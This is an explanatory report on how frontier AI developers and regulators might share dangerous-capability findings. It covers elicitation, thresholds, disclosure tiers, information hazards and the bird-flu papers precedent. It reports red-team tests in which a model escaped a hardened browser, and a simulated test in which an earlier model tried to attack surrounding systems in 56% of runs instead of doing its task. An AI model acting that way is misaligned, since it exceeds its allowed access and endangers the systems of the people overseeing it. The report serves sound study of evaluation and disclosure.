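# Confidential Sharing of Dangerous-Capability Findings Among AI Developers and Regulators

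## Why one developer's finding matters to the others

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, and often while they are still training it, they test whether it can do things that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Evidence that a model can do such a thing is a dangerous-capability finding. At first, only the company that ran the tests knows about the finding. But its rivals build their models in much the same way, so their models may have the same ability, even if they haven't tested for it. A regulator that learns of the finding may want those rivals to test again, restrict access to their models or pause training, but it can't sensibly ask for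 this unless they learn some of what the first company knows.

### Testing for a dangerous capability

Developers mostly set their own rules for this testing, in documents called safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It provides for automated tests and "deep dives". Automated tests produce a score that serves as a proxy for the capability, and OpenAI decides beforehand which score counts as a warning. Deep dives are slower and more expensive. Experts may try to draw out the harmful behaviour by hand, outside evaluators may repeat the work, or a laboratory study may check whether the model's advice helps people do laboratory work. An internal committee then weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score.

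On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the top cyber level of its framework. By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached that level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. While working through that set, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine, and it went from an ordinary account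 to full control of a hardened operating system.

The finding was a judgement, and it remained uncertain for more than three weeks. Anyone passing findings between companies has to decide whether to send the early, doubtful version or wait for the later one.

### Elicitation

Simply asking a model to do a task does not reveal everything it can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, software tools, further training or more computing time. OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Its testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available "scaffold", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. Even so, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better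 methods after the test.

A positive test result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a model breaks into a hardened system during a test, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it, and the result alone does not show which. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test configuration. It also cites Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, which observed that models that fail when asked without preparation or tools often succeed with better elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions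 to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release.

Developers know this but do not always show that their elicitation effort was enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point. The company's framework listed prompt engineering, further training and tool use as elicitation methods but gave no evidence that these matched what real attackers would try.

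### What a threshold triggers

A finding has consequences inside the company when it shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the model-testing organisation METR compares twelve developers' frameworks, defines these thresholds as the points at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new protections. Responses vary, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists the usual ones as disclosure to the company's governing bodies or to government, stricter safeguards, and a halt to release or even development.

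OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have security controls on the model during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. For a Critical model, the duties begin during development, and the 2025 framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be. With Astra, the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first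 limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Each company sets these thresholds for itself and can change them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). "We crossed our threshold" is therefore a poor message to send to a rival, whose threshold may be different. Companies also promise less about informing outsiders than about acting internally. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this commitment does not extend to rival developers.

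### What a finding about one model says about another

A model acquires a skill like Astra's through training rather than line-by-line programming. Developers train a very large network on a great deal of text and code, and give it long practice on tasks that a computer can mark. Frontier developers use similar network designs, overlapping public data and broadly similar amounts of computing power, so if one company's model develops a dangerous skill, another's probably will at some point. A single software flaw often affects many products. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI failures may likewise carry over between models, and recommends centres that would send each report to everyone it might concern.

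Capabilities also advance quickly. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber in February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, it declared Astra Critical. A rival that trails by a few months could plausibly reach the same threshold while officials are still discussing the first case.

The inference is far from certain. One company may have trained its model heavily on security tasks while another filtered such material out. The capability may depend on a scaffold that only one company has built. Findings about what a model *can* do probably transfer better than findings about what it *tends* to do, since tendencies depend heavily on the last stages of training. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor to which it compares Astra, attempted this in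 56% of runs without production safeguards. Astra never did, although it is more capable at hacking. If behaviour can differ that much between two models from one company, a regulator should be cautious about assuming that one company's findings about behaviour apply to another's models.

Developers also learn little from a rival's silence. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found that only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model. The companies may have tested the others in private, but an outsider cannot tell whether those tests came back clean or whether they took place at all.

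If one company holds back a dangerous model and another releases an equivalent without safeguards, the first company's caution does little to protect the public. Under OpenAI's rules, if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections, it may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It can hardly confirm this without knowing what the other developer's model can do. Information about other developers' models can also lead a company to be more cautious. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that a developer may revise its own safety levels after learning of new capabilities or risks elsewhere.

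### Three routes, and what blocks them

Developers can share findings directly with each other. The main existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recounts that its members agreed in March 2025 to share information on "capabilities of concern". Sharing this way gets a finding to engineers who can use it immediately. But only companies in the arrangement receive it, and none of them has to act on it.

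A finding can also go from the developer to a government and from there to other developers. This is the only route on which the finding could arrive with an order attached, and a government can reach companies that the original developer would never talk to. Both steps are currently weak. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a US early-warning system, points out that neither of the two Commerce Department bodies it considers, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a mandate to compel reports of AI incidents. A capability discovered in a laboratory also may not count as an incident under a given reporting rule if it has not yet caused harm. The government needs separate legal authority to pass one company's information to its competitors.

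The remaining route is publication, which OpenAI used with Astra. Publication is quick and reaches companies that belong to no forum and share no regulator. It also reaches attackers, so the publisher has to withhold some details. OpenAI's August post named the model, the threshold and the new security controls, but omitted the test scores and the elicitation methods, which a rival would need to repeat the test.

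Four obstacles recur on these routes. The first is information hazard, the risk from spreading true information. An account of how testers elicited a capability may show others how to do it, so *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The second is that the same account may reveal trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information, such as training methods, that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The third is government classification, which can restrict access to a finding that touches on state secrets. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The fourth is antitrust law, which restrains collusion between competitors. It leaves room for exchanges of technical threat data, but existing guidance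 does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

### Developers A, B and C

A hypothetical case combines these difficulties, and later sections return to it. Developer A runs its usual cyber tests on a new model, and the model stays below A's threshold. A's testers then try another elicitation method, which combines extra training on security tasks with long runs using purpose-built tools. The model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in several hardened systems without help, crossing the threshold only under this method. Developers B and C have models of similar size and age. They have tested them with careful prompts and standard tools and found no such capability. A tells the regulator, which must decide what to tell B and C and what to require of them.

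How much B's clean result should reassure the regulator depends on how likely B's tests were to detect the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that after hearing from A, the regulator puts the chance that B's model has the capability at 60%. Suppose also that B's tests never give a false alarm but detect the capability, when it is present, only one time in five. The chance that the model has the capability and the tests miss it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that it lacks the capability is 0.4. After a clean result, the probability that the model has the capability is then 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.40), or about 55%, only slightly below the original 60%. If B had used a method that catches the capability nine times in ten, the same result would have lowered the probability to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40), or about 13%. The regulator therefore cannot interpret B's result without knowing how B tested,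 and it needs to know something about A's method to judge whether B's was strong enough.

B and C can do more when the regulator tells them more. If it tells them only that a competitor has crossed a cyber threshold, they may well rerun their existing tests and find nothing again. If it adds that standard tests miss the capability, they know to look harder, but not where. If it hands over A's method, they can check quickly, but they also learn how to make their own models better at hacking, using research A paid for.

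Deciding what to require is no easier. If the regulator orders B and C to pause because of A's evidence, it could stop work on two models that may be harmless. If it does nothing, A delays its product while B and C release on schedule because they searched less thoroughly, which gives A a reason to search less thoroughly next time. The obvious middle course is to order B and C to test again to a stated standard of effort. The regulator would then have to write a standard demanding enough to expose the capability without giving away the method, working from whatever A chose to put in its report.

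## What a report must contain for a regulator to act on other developers

Developer A's report could range from a single sentence to hundreds of pages with the test code attached. From least to most revealing, it could include the fact that a model crossed a threshold; the domain; the test and the model's score; A's confidence and any outside check; the relevant properties of the model; the kind of elicitation; and the exact method and the model's outputs.

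### What each layer allows

If A reports only that its model crossed a threshold, the regulator can do little more than raise an alert and ask every frontier developer to tighten security around its newest model. It cannot tell B and C what to test. Thresholds also differ between companies, although in biology the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among its members on one core threshold.

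If the report also names the domain, the regulator knows which experts to call and who needs to prepare. After a biological finding, for instance, companies that make DNA to order could check how they screen their orders. The regulator can also require B to retest its model, although B would probably just rerun the tests the model has already passed.

A regulator can learn little from a test score unless it knows which scores would have been worrying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. Under one criterion, the report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. In the paper's invented example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level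 skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it. A regulator that received only the figure "72%" could easily mistake it for proof of danger. If the regulator also knows the ranges, it can tell B to run the same test and can interpret B's score in the same way. This assumes that B can obtain the test, which may be private, and that the test works on B's model.

The regulator also needs to know how sure A is of its finding. *STREAM* calls for the number of runs, the margin of error and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which then vouches for it in the public report. A well-checked finding might justify delaying B's release for a few weeks while B runs its own tests, but an unchecked one hardly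 justifies more than asking B to test. Neither is direct evidence about B's model, and even a badly flawed evaluation can meet the *STREAM* standard if the report discloses enough for readers to find the flaws.

Details of A's model help the regulator decide which rivals to approach. If A reports how much computing power it used in training, and whether the capability appeared only after a particular round of further training, the regulator can look for models of similar scale or with similar further training, although computing power is only a rough guide to capability. A should also state which version it tested and with which safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that a version without safeguards sometimes scores lower, perhaps because the training that stops a model refusing also damages its performance.

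If the regulator knows what kind of elicitation was used, it can set a standard of effort. A might report that it used further training on security tasks, long runs with purpose-built tools and 400 hours of staff time. The regulator could then reject a retest in which B only varied its prompts. Some developers already publish this information in general terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's framework that lists further training, several copies of a model working together, optimised prompts and connections to outside tools. The assessors gave it 75% for this item and suggested adding specifics, such as the computing power spent on further training. With only a general description, B would still have to find the right variant itself.

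If A's report includes the exact method and outputs, B can repeat the test closely, and the regulator can give real weight to a result that shows no dangerous capability. The same details could also spread the capability, but the regulator may not need to hold them if someone competent can apply the method to B's model. Any lasting restriction on B should depend on a result from B's own model, because even a complete report from A is weak grounds for one.

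### How much elicitation changes a result

Sharing the method is worthwhile only if the method strongly affects the result. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of one part of the method, the amount of computing a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), they gave three successive models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic hard problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens (fragments of words), roughly ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

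The gains varied greatly by subject:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
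| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the software tests had less room to improve because evaluators already run those tests with large budgets, but this does not explain the medical result. A regulator therefore cannot apply a standard correction for weak elicitation to a rival's low score.

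The cyber results are closer to Developer A's case. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier UK AISI data on ten models and 71 hacking puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even this generous test did not measure their full ability. The researchers deliberately used simple techniques and did not try further training, which was half of A's method.

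Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25.2 points when the model learned whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. An attacker can often see at once whether a break-in has worked, so a cyber retest without this feedback would probably understate the danger. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, mainly by solving harder problems more reliably. If B keeps the same test budget, its tests may miss more with each new model.

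*Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. So when A finds a capability and B does not, the reason may be a difference in their testing rather than in their models.

### What a clean retest is worth

As in the earlier example, how much a clean result from B should reassure the regulator depends on how often the retest catches the capability. Suppose the regulator starts from a 40% chance that B's model crosses the threshold and the retest gives no false alarms (the numbers are again invented). A clean result lowers that chance to about 32% if the retest lacks A's method and catches 30% of true cases, but to about 6% if it uses the method and catches 90%.

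In general, if *p* is the chance before the retest and *s* is the share of true cases that the retest catches, the chance that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

If telling B only the kind of elicitation A used raised the share caught to 70%, a clean result would leave about a 17% chance that B's model has the capability. This partial disclosure would bring more than half the improvement from sharing the full method, and A would reveal less.

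Repeating the weak test is a poor substitute for adding the step it omits, because runs that omit the same step tend to fail for the same reason. If each run had an independent 30% chance of catching the capability, seven runs would catch about 92% of true cases. But if the skill of B's model appears only after further training on security tasks, the seventh round of prompting will probably miss it too.

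The assumption of no false alarms also needs care when the method includes further training, because the training may teach the model a skill it did not have before. If B repeats A's training and gets a positive result, B has learned what somebody with full access to the model could make it do. That matters a great deal if a thief might copy the model or if B plans to publish it for anyone to modify. It is weaker evidence of what a customer could do by typing questions into B's website.

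### Whether rivals' models are similar enough

The 40% starting point assumes that B's model resembles A's. If the regulator had good reason to think the two differ, it might start at 10%. The chance after the weak retest would then be about 7%, nearly as low as after the strong retest with a 40% starting point. Information about the models can therefore partly replace information about the method, and it may be less dangerous to share.

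UK AISI's experiment offers some indirect evidence that different developers' models resemble each other. On the hacking puzzles, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models all kept improving as their budgets grew. On FrontierMath, the oldest model from each company levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On both tests, a model's generation seems to matter more than which company made it. The companies differed more on Humanity's Last Exam. When the models were told whether their answers were right, two of Anthropic's three were still improving at the budget limit, while all three of OpenAI's had levelled off.

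This evidence covers only two companies, and similar curves do not show that two models can carry out the same attack. The leading model can also be well ahead of the others for a time. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in 2026 was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, so a finding that it could do this would not have applied to the models tested earlier. A rival may catch up within months, though, so the regulator would have to repeat the test on B's next model.

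Differences in how companies build their tests also cause problems. Some of the 66 experts interviewed for a 2024 proposal by policy researchers pointed out that one company's evaluation cannot always be transferred easily to another company's model. A poor result might then reflect a bad fit between B's model and A's test software. The evidence as a whole seems strong enough to justify ordering a retest, but too weak to justify restricting B based on A's result alone.

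### Who would receive what

Those interviews led to a scheme for "coordinated disclosure" of dual-use capabilities, meaning capabilities that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. It borrows from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a software flaw often reports it privately so that others can fix it before attackers learn of it. A developer, hired evaluator, independent researcher or government tester who finds such a capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the important ones to working groups of "defenders", each under a lead agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead on cyberattacks, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons.

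Triage would adapt a method the cybersecurity agency uses for software flaws. Officials weigh features such as potential harm to the public and ease of exploitation, then assign each case a level such as "track", "attend" or "act". The researchers estimated that 15 staff with about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them at first from five to ten companies.

Each report would identify the model and fully describe the dual-use tests, their results, the scale of the testing effort, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques used in training and further training, because competitors or thieves could exploit them. This omission is serious in A's case because A's finding depended on further training. The regulator might conclude from the report that B needs a retest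 without learning how B should run one.

The proposal lists retesting similar models among the possible government responses, but neither of its two worked scenarios includes it. In the cyber scenario, the government uses the reported model to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, so when a foreign adversary builds an equivalent model a year later, its attacks have little effect. The scheme is therefore better suited to helping potential victims prepare than to checking rival developers.

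*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes giving rivals more information. Governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute their own reports would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities. The version for competitors could omit A's name, although they might guess it from the tests. For biological capabilities, rivals would also receive details of the scaffolding and further training that testers used. But only governments would receive descriptions of how to optimise a model for particular biological capabilities. An account of further training like A's, applied to biology, could fit either category. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap and does not propose a precise dividing line.

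In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divided the same kind of information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted networks, and private. Trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The Forum placed elicitation details in the middle tier after experts disagreed, with many favouring publication. It suggests developers might safely publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit stay private until the developer fixes them or a set time passes, such as 12 months.

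| Information | Coordinated disclosure (2024) | *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Coordinator, then relevant defenders | Governments, contributing developers and independent experts | Main findings public; detailed analysis for trusted networks |
| Elicitation | Omits techniques for further training | Contributing developers receive details for biological tests | Trusted networks, including other developers |
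| Training data | Omitted | Mostly governments only | Private, with access for government agencies where appropriate |

The Forum's tiers also change with the result. Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public version may therefore contain little more than an alert in the cases where B most needs detail, and B would have to belong to the trusted network to get that detail.

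### Pausing on another developer's result

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) goes further than a retest. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the finding and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
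5. Work resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on voluntary action under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor that tests several companies' models, or a legal duty.

B needs less information to start such a pause than to end it. To stop related work, B needs to know the domain and enough about A's model to judge which of its own projects count as related. To resume, it has to show either that its model lacks the capability or that its safeguards are adequate. If B cannot run a test that would reveal the capability, a clean result from the tests it can run proves little, and B could stay paused for a long time even if its model is harmless. A shared auditor might prevent this by applying A's method to B's model without showing the method to B.

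### What governments and developers have adopted

The United States has not created the proposed coordinator. The 2024 proposal built on Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Industry has made more progress on a common language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include two December 2024 guides to kinds of safety tests and a February 2025 brief on thresholds. One of the guides sorts biological tests by method and by domain, which should help two companies tell whether they ran comparable tests. Ten days after the brief on reporting tiers, the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement. The agreement provides a way to give the notice in Alaga and Schuett's third step but does not require developers to pause.

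## How describing a capability can spread it

Developer A's method would help B and C test their own models, but it could also help somebody build or misuse the capability. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) sorts the risks from spreading true information partly by the form the information takes. Some of his categories closely match the layers of a capability report.

A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because a well-prepared reader can work them out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, so even a hint about where to look saves effort.

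The news that A's model has crossed a cyber threshold is mostly an attention hazard. People in the field already suspect that models can learn to hack at this level, and the news confirms that one has. The general kind of elicitation used is an idea hazard, since an engineer at a rival company who hears that extra training on security tasks made the difference can plan the rest. The exact method and the model's outputs are both data hazards. Any criminal can use a working attack on an unpatched flaw, but a method for eliciting such attacks is useful only to somebody who has a capable model.

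Trying to keep a capability secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. If a regulator ordered every frontier developer to retest for one narrow skill and refused to explain, their staff could probably guess why.

### Leaks and spillover

A's report can leak to people who would misuse the capability, such as criminals or a hostile government. It can also do harm if only the intended companies receive it, because B may use A's method to make its own model stronger. Bostrom calls the first danger an enemy hazard and the second a competitiveness hazard, and he treats the loss of a firm's intellectual property as a special case of the second. Capability spillover is a commercial loss for A, and it may also endanger the public because a second company now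 has a dangerous model, perhaps with weaker security or looser rules about who may use it.

Spillover can happen in steps. First, B learns that the result is possible. Bostrom observes that demonstrating an achievement can by itself make others more likely to repeat it. B's managers may have refused to fund a line of research because they doubted it would work, and A's success removes that doubt.

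Next, learning which approach worked shortens B's search. Suppose B's engineers have ten ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to try. They would need 5.5 months on average to find it. If A's report narrowed the ideas to three, the average would fall to two months. If B then received A's prompts, training data or tools, it would no longer need to search and might repeat the work within days. The numbers are invented, and the steps are an argument about how research proceeds, not a measured effect.

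An experiment with software fixes shows how much a precise protective message can reveal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research organisation's work on models that anyone can download, includes an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, one such model, turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

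The retest can also spread the capability. To repeat A's result, B may have to train a version of its model to be better at hacking, which it then has to guard or delete. B's managers may prefer to keep it, because companies will pay for help finding and fixing security flaws.

### How fast capabilities spread anyway

Withholding A's method achieves little if others are about to find it themselves. The best evidence on this is the gap between closed models, which run on systems their developers control, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index, which combines many tests. Its October 2025 figure was three months.

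UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. UK AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's cyber index placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

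These figures measure diffusion from all causes together. Open-weight developers may catch up through published research, new staff, cheaper computing, their own discoveries, or distillation (training one model on another's answers). The figures do not show how much confidential reports contribute or whether such reports leak.

The gap between closed and open-weight models suggests a rough limit on what secrecy can achieve. If an open-weight model will have the capability in six months anyway, a leak today brings the danger forward by about six months at most. UK AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equivalent ones without safeguards.

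The limit may be looser after a sudden jump in capability. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. UK AISI also cautions against applying its figures to other capabilities, such as biology. B, as a frontier developer, may also be much closer to A than any open-weight developer is.

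### The bird-flu papers

Biologists have already tried to publish a dangerous finding while reserving the details for people who needed them. By 2011, two research groups had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The results could help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain emerging in nature, but they could also help someone make one.

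The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this non-binding advice on 20 December 2011 and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented and reported that the journals replied cautiously. In a statement reproduced by the science writer Carl Zimmer, *Science* said its response would depend heavily on a written plan for supplying the omitted details to responsible scientists.

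In January 2012 the researchers paused this line of work for 60 days. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, who read the full and redacted papers under tight security. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints their report. Some participants pointed out that nobody had a practical way to limit access. A restricted channel would need rules on who qualified, an organisation to run it and secure delivery to laboratories worldwide, all within the laws of many countries. Redaction would also have hidden little from experts, because the researchers had used familiar methods. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, since health agencies needed the results urgently.

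On 29 February, a senior US health official announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider, The Scientist reported in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*. When the board met at the end of March, it had revised papers, new data on the virus in nature and a classified briefing. One of the researchers had clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Board members also asked about the restricted channel and were told that the government had not yet found one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

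After the meeting, NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper. The majority no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse, and expected them to help with surveillance and international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that health agencies could make much immediate use of it.

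On 20 April the director of the National Institutes of Health announced that he and the health secretary supported full publication, *The Scientist* reported. *Science* was still waiting for Dutch regulators to decide, according to HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish* (2012).

The missing channel was only one reason for the reversal. The majority also judged the revised papers less dangerous. But without a channel, officials had to either publish the details to everyone or withhold them from scientists who could have used them. Both sides of the 12–6 vote agreed that the government needed a channel for future cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that the debate involved security, science, health, export and international policy, which may help explain why more than three months was not enough time to build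 a channel. An AI regulator would have fewer recipients, but it would probably still need a working channel before the first urgent finding arrived.

### When another layer is worth sharing

The regulator can decide about each layer of A's report separately. It should pass on a further layer if the harm it expects to avert at the receiving developers is greater than the harm it expects from the layer's spread. For Developer B, the condition is

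*p* × *g* × *H* > *a* × *L* + *b* × *S*.

*p* is the chance that B's model has the capability, *g* is how much the layer raises the chance that B's retest catches the capability when it is present, and *H* is the harm if B releases the model unaware of it. On the other side, *a* is the added chance of a leak, *L* is the harm from a leak, *b* is the added chance of spillover, and *S* is the harm from spillover.

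The earlier retest example supplies *p*, at 40%, and the shares of true cases caught: 30% without A's help, 70% with the kind of elicitation and 90% with the exact method. Suppose that an unwitting release would do 100 units of harm, a leak 200 and spillover 40. With invented chances of leak and spillover, the comparison looks like this:

| Layer added | Harm averted | Harm from a leak | Harm from spillover | Balance |
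|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of elicitation | 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 | 0.01 × 200 = 2 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | +12 |
| Exact method | 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 | 0.03 × 200 = 6 | 0.20 × 40 = 8 | −6 |

The regulator should tell B the kind of elicitation but not the exact method. If *p* were 80%, sharing the exact method would avert 16 units of harm and add an expected 14, so it would be just worthwhile. The answer could also differ for C, whose security might be better or worse than B's. The calculation assumes that B would act on a positive result. If B would ignore it, the extra detail averts no harm, and the regulator needs the power to restrict B's model more than it needs A's method.

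Nobody will know these quantities precisely. After its divided vote, NSABB acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Its draft report lists four attributes that may justify restricting a bird-flu finding: the potential harm is substantial, it could happen soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and someone who wanted to misuse the finding would need little more information and only readily available skills and materials. The board did not settle whether a finding must have all four, and it allowed that one might outweigh the rest. These attributes carry over fairly well to AI.

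### Ways to share less

Instead of a method, A could send B a test, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum has used its sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets related to cyber and biological risks. In A's case, though, new tasks might not help much, because B's existing tasks may already be hard enough, and B doesn't know how to bring out its model's full ability on them. B might also train its model on the new tasks, deliberately or by accident, which could teach the model the skill and would spoil the test.

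Alternatively, a third party could run the retest, as the shared auditor in a coordinated pause might. UK AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 alongside other developers' models, so one outside body can run the same tests across companies. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but testing a closed model like B's would require B's cooperation or legal authority, and A's method would require enough access to train the model further. Holding both A's method and access to B's model would make the third party an attractive target for thieves. Even so, this arrangement fits A's case best, because it provides the stronger retest without giving B the method.

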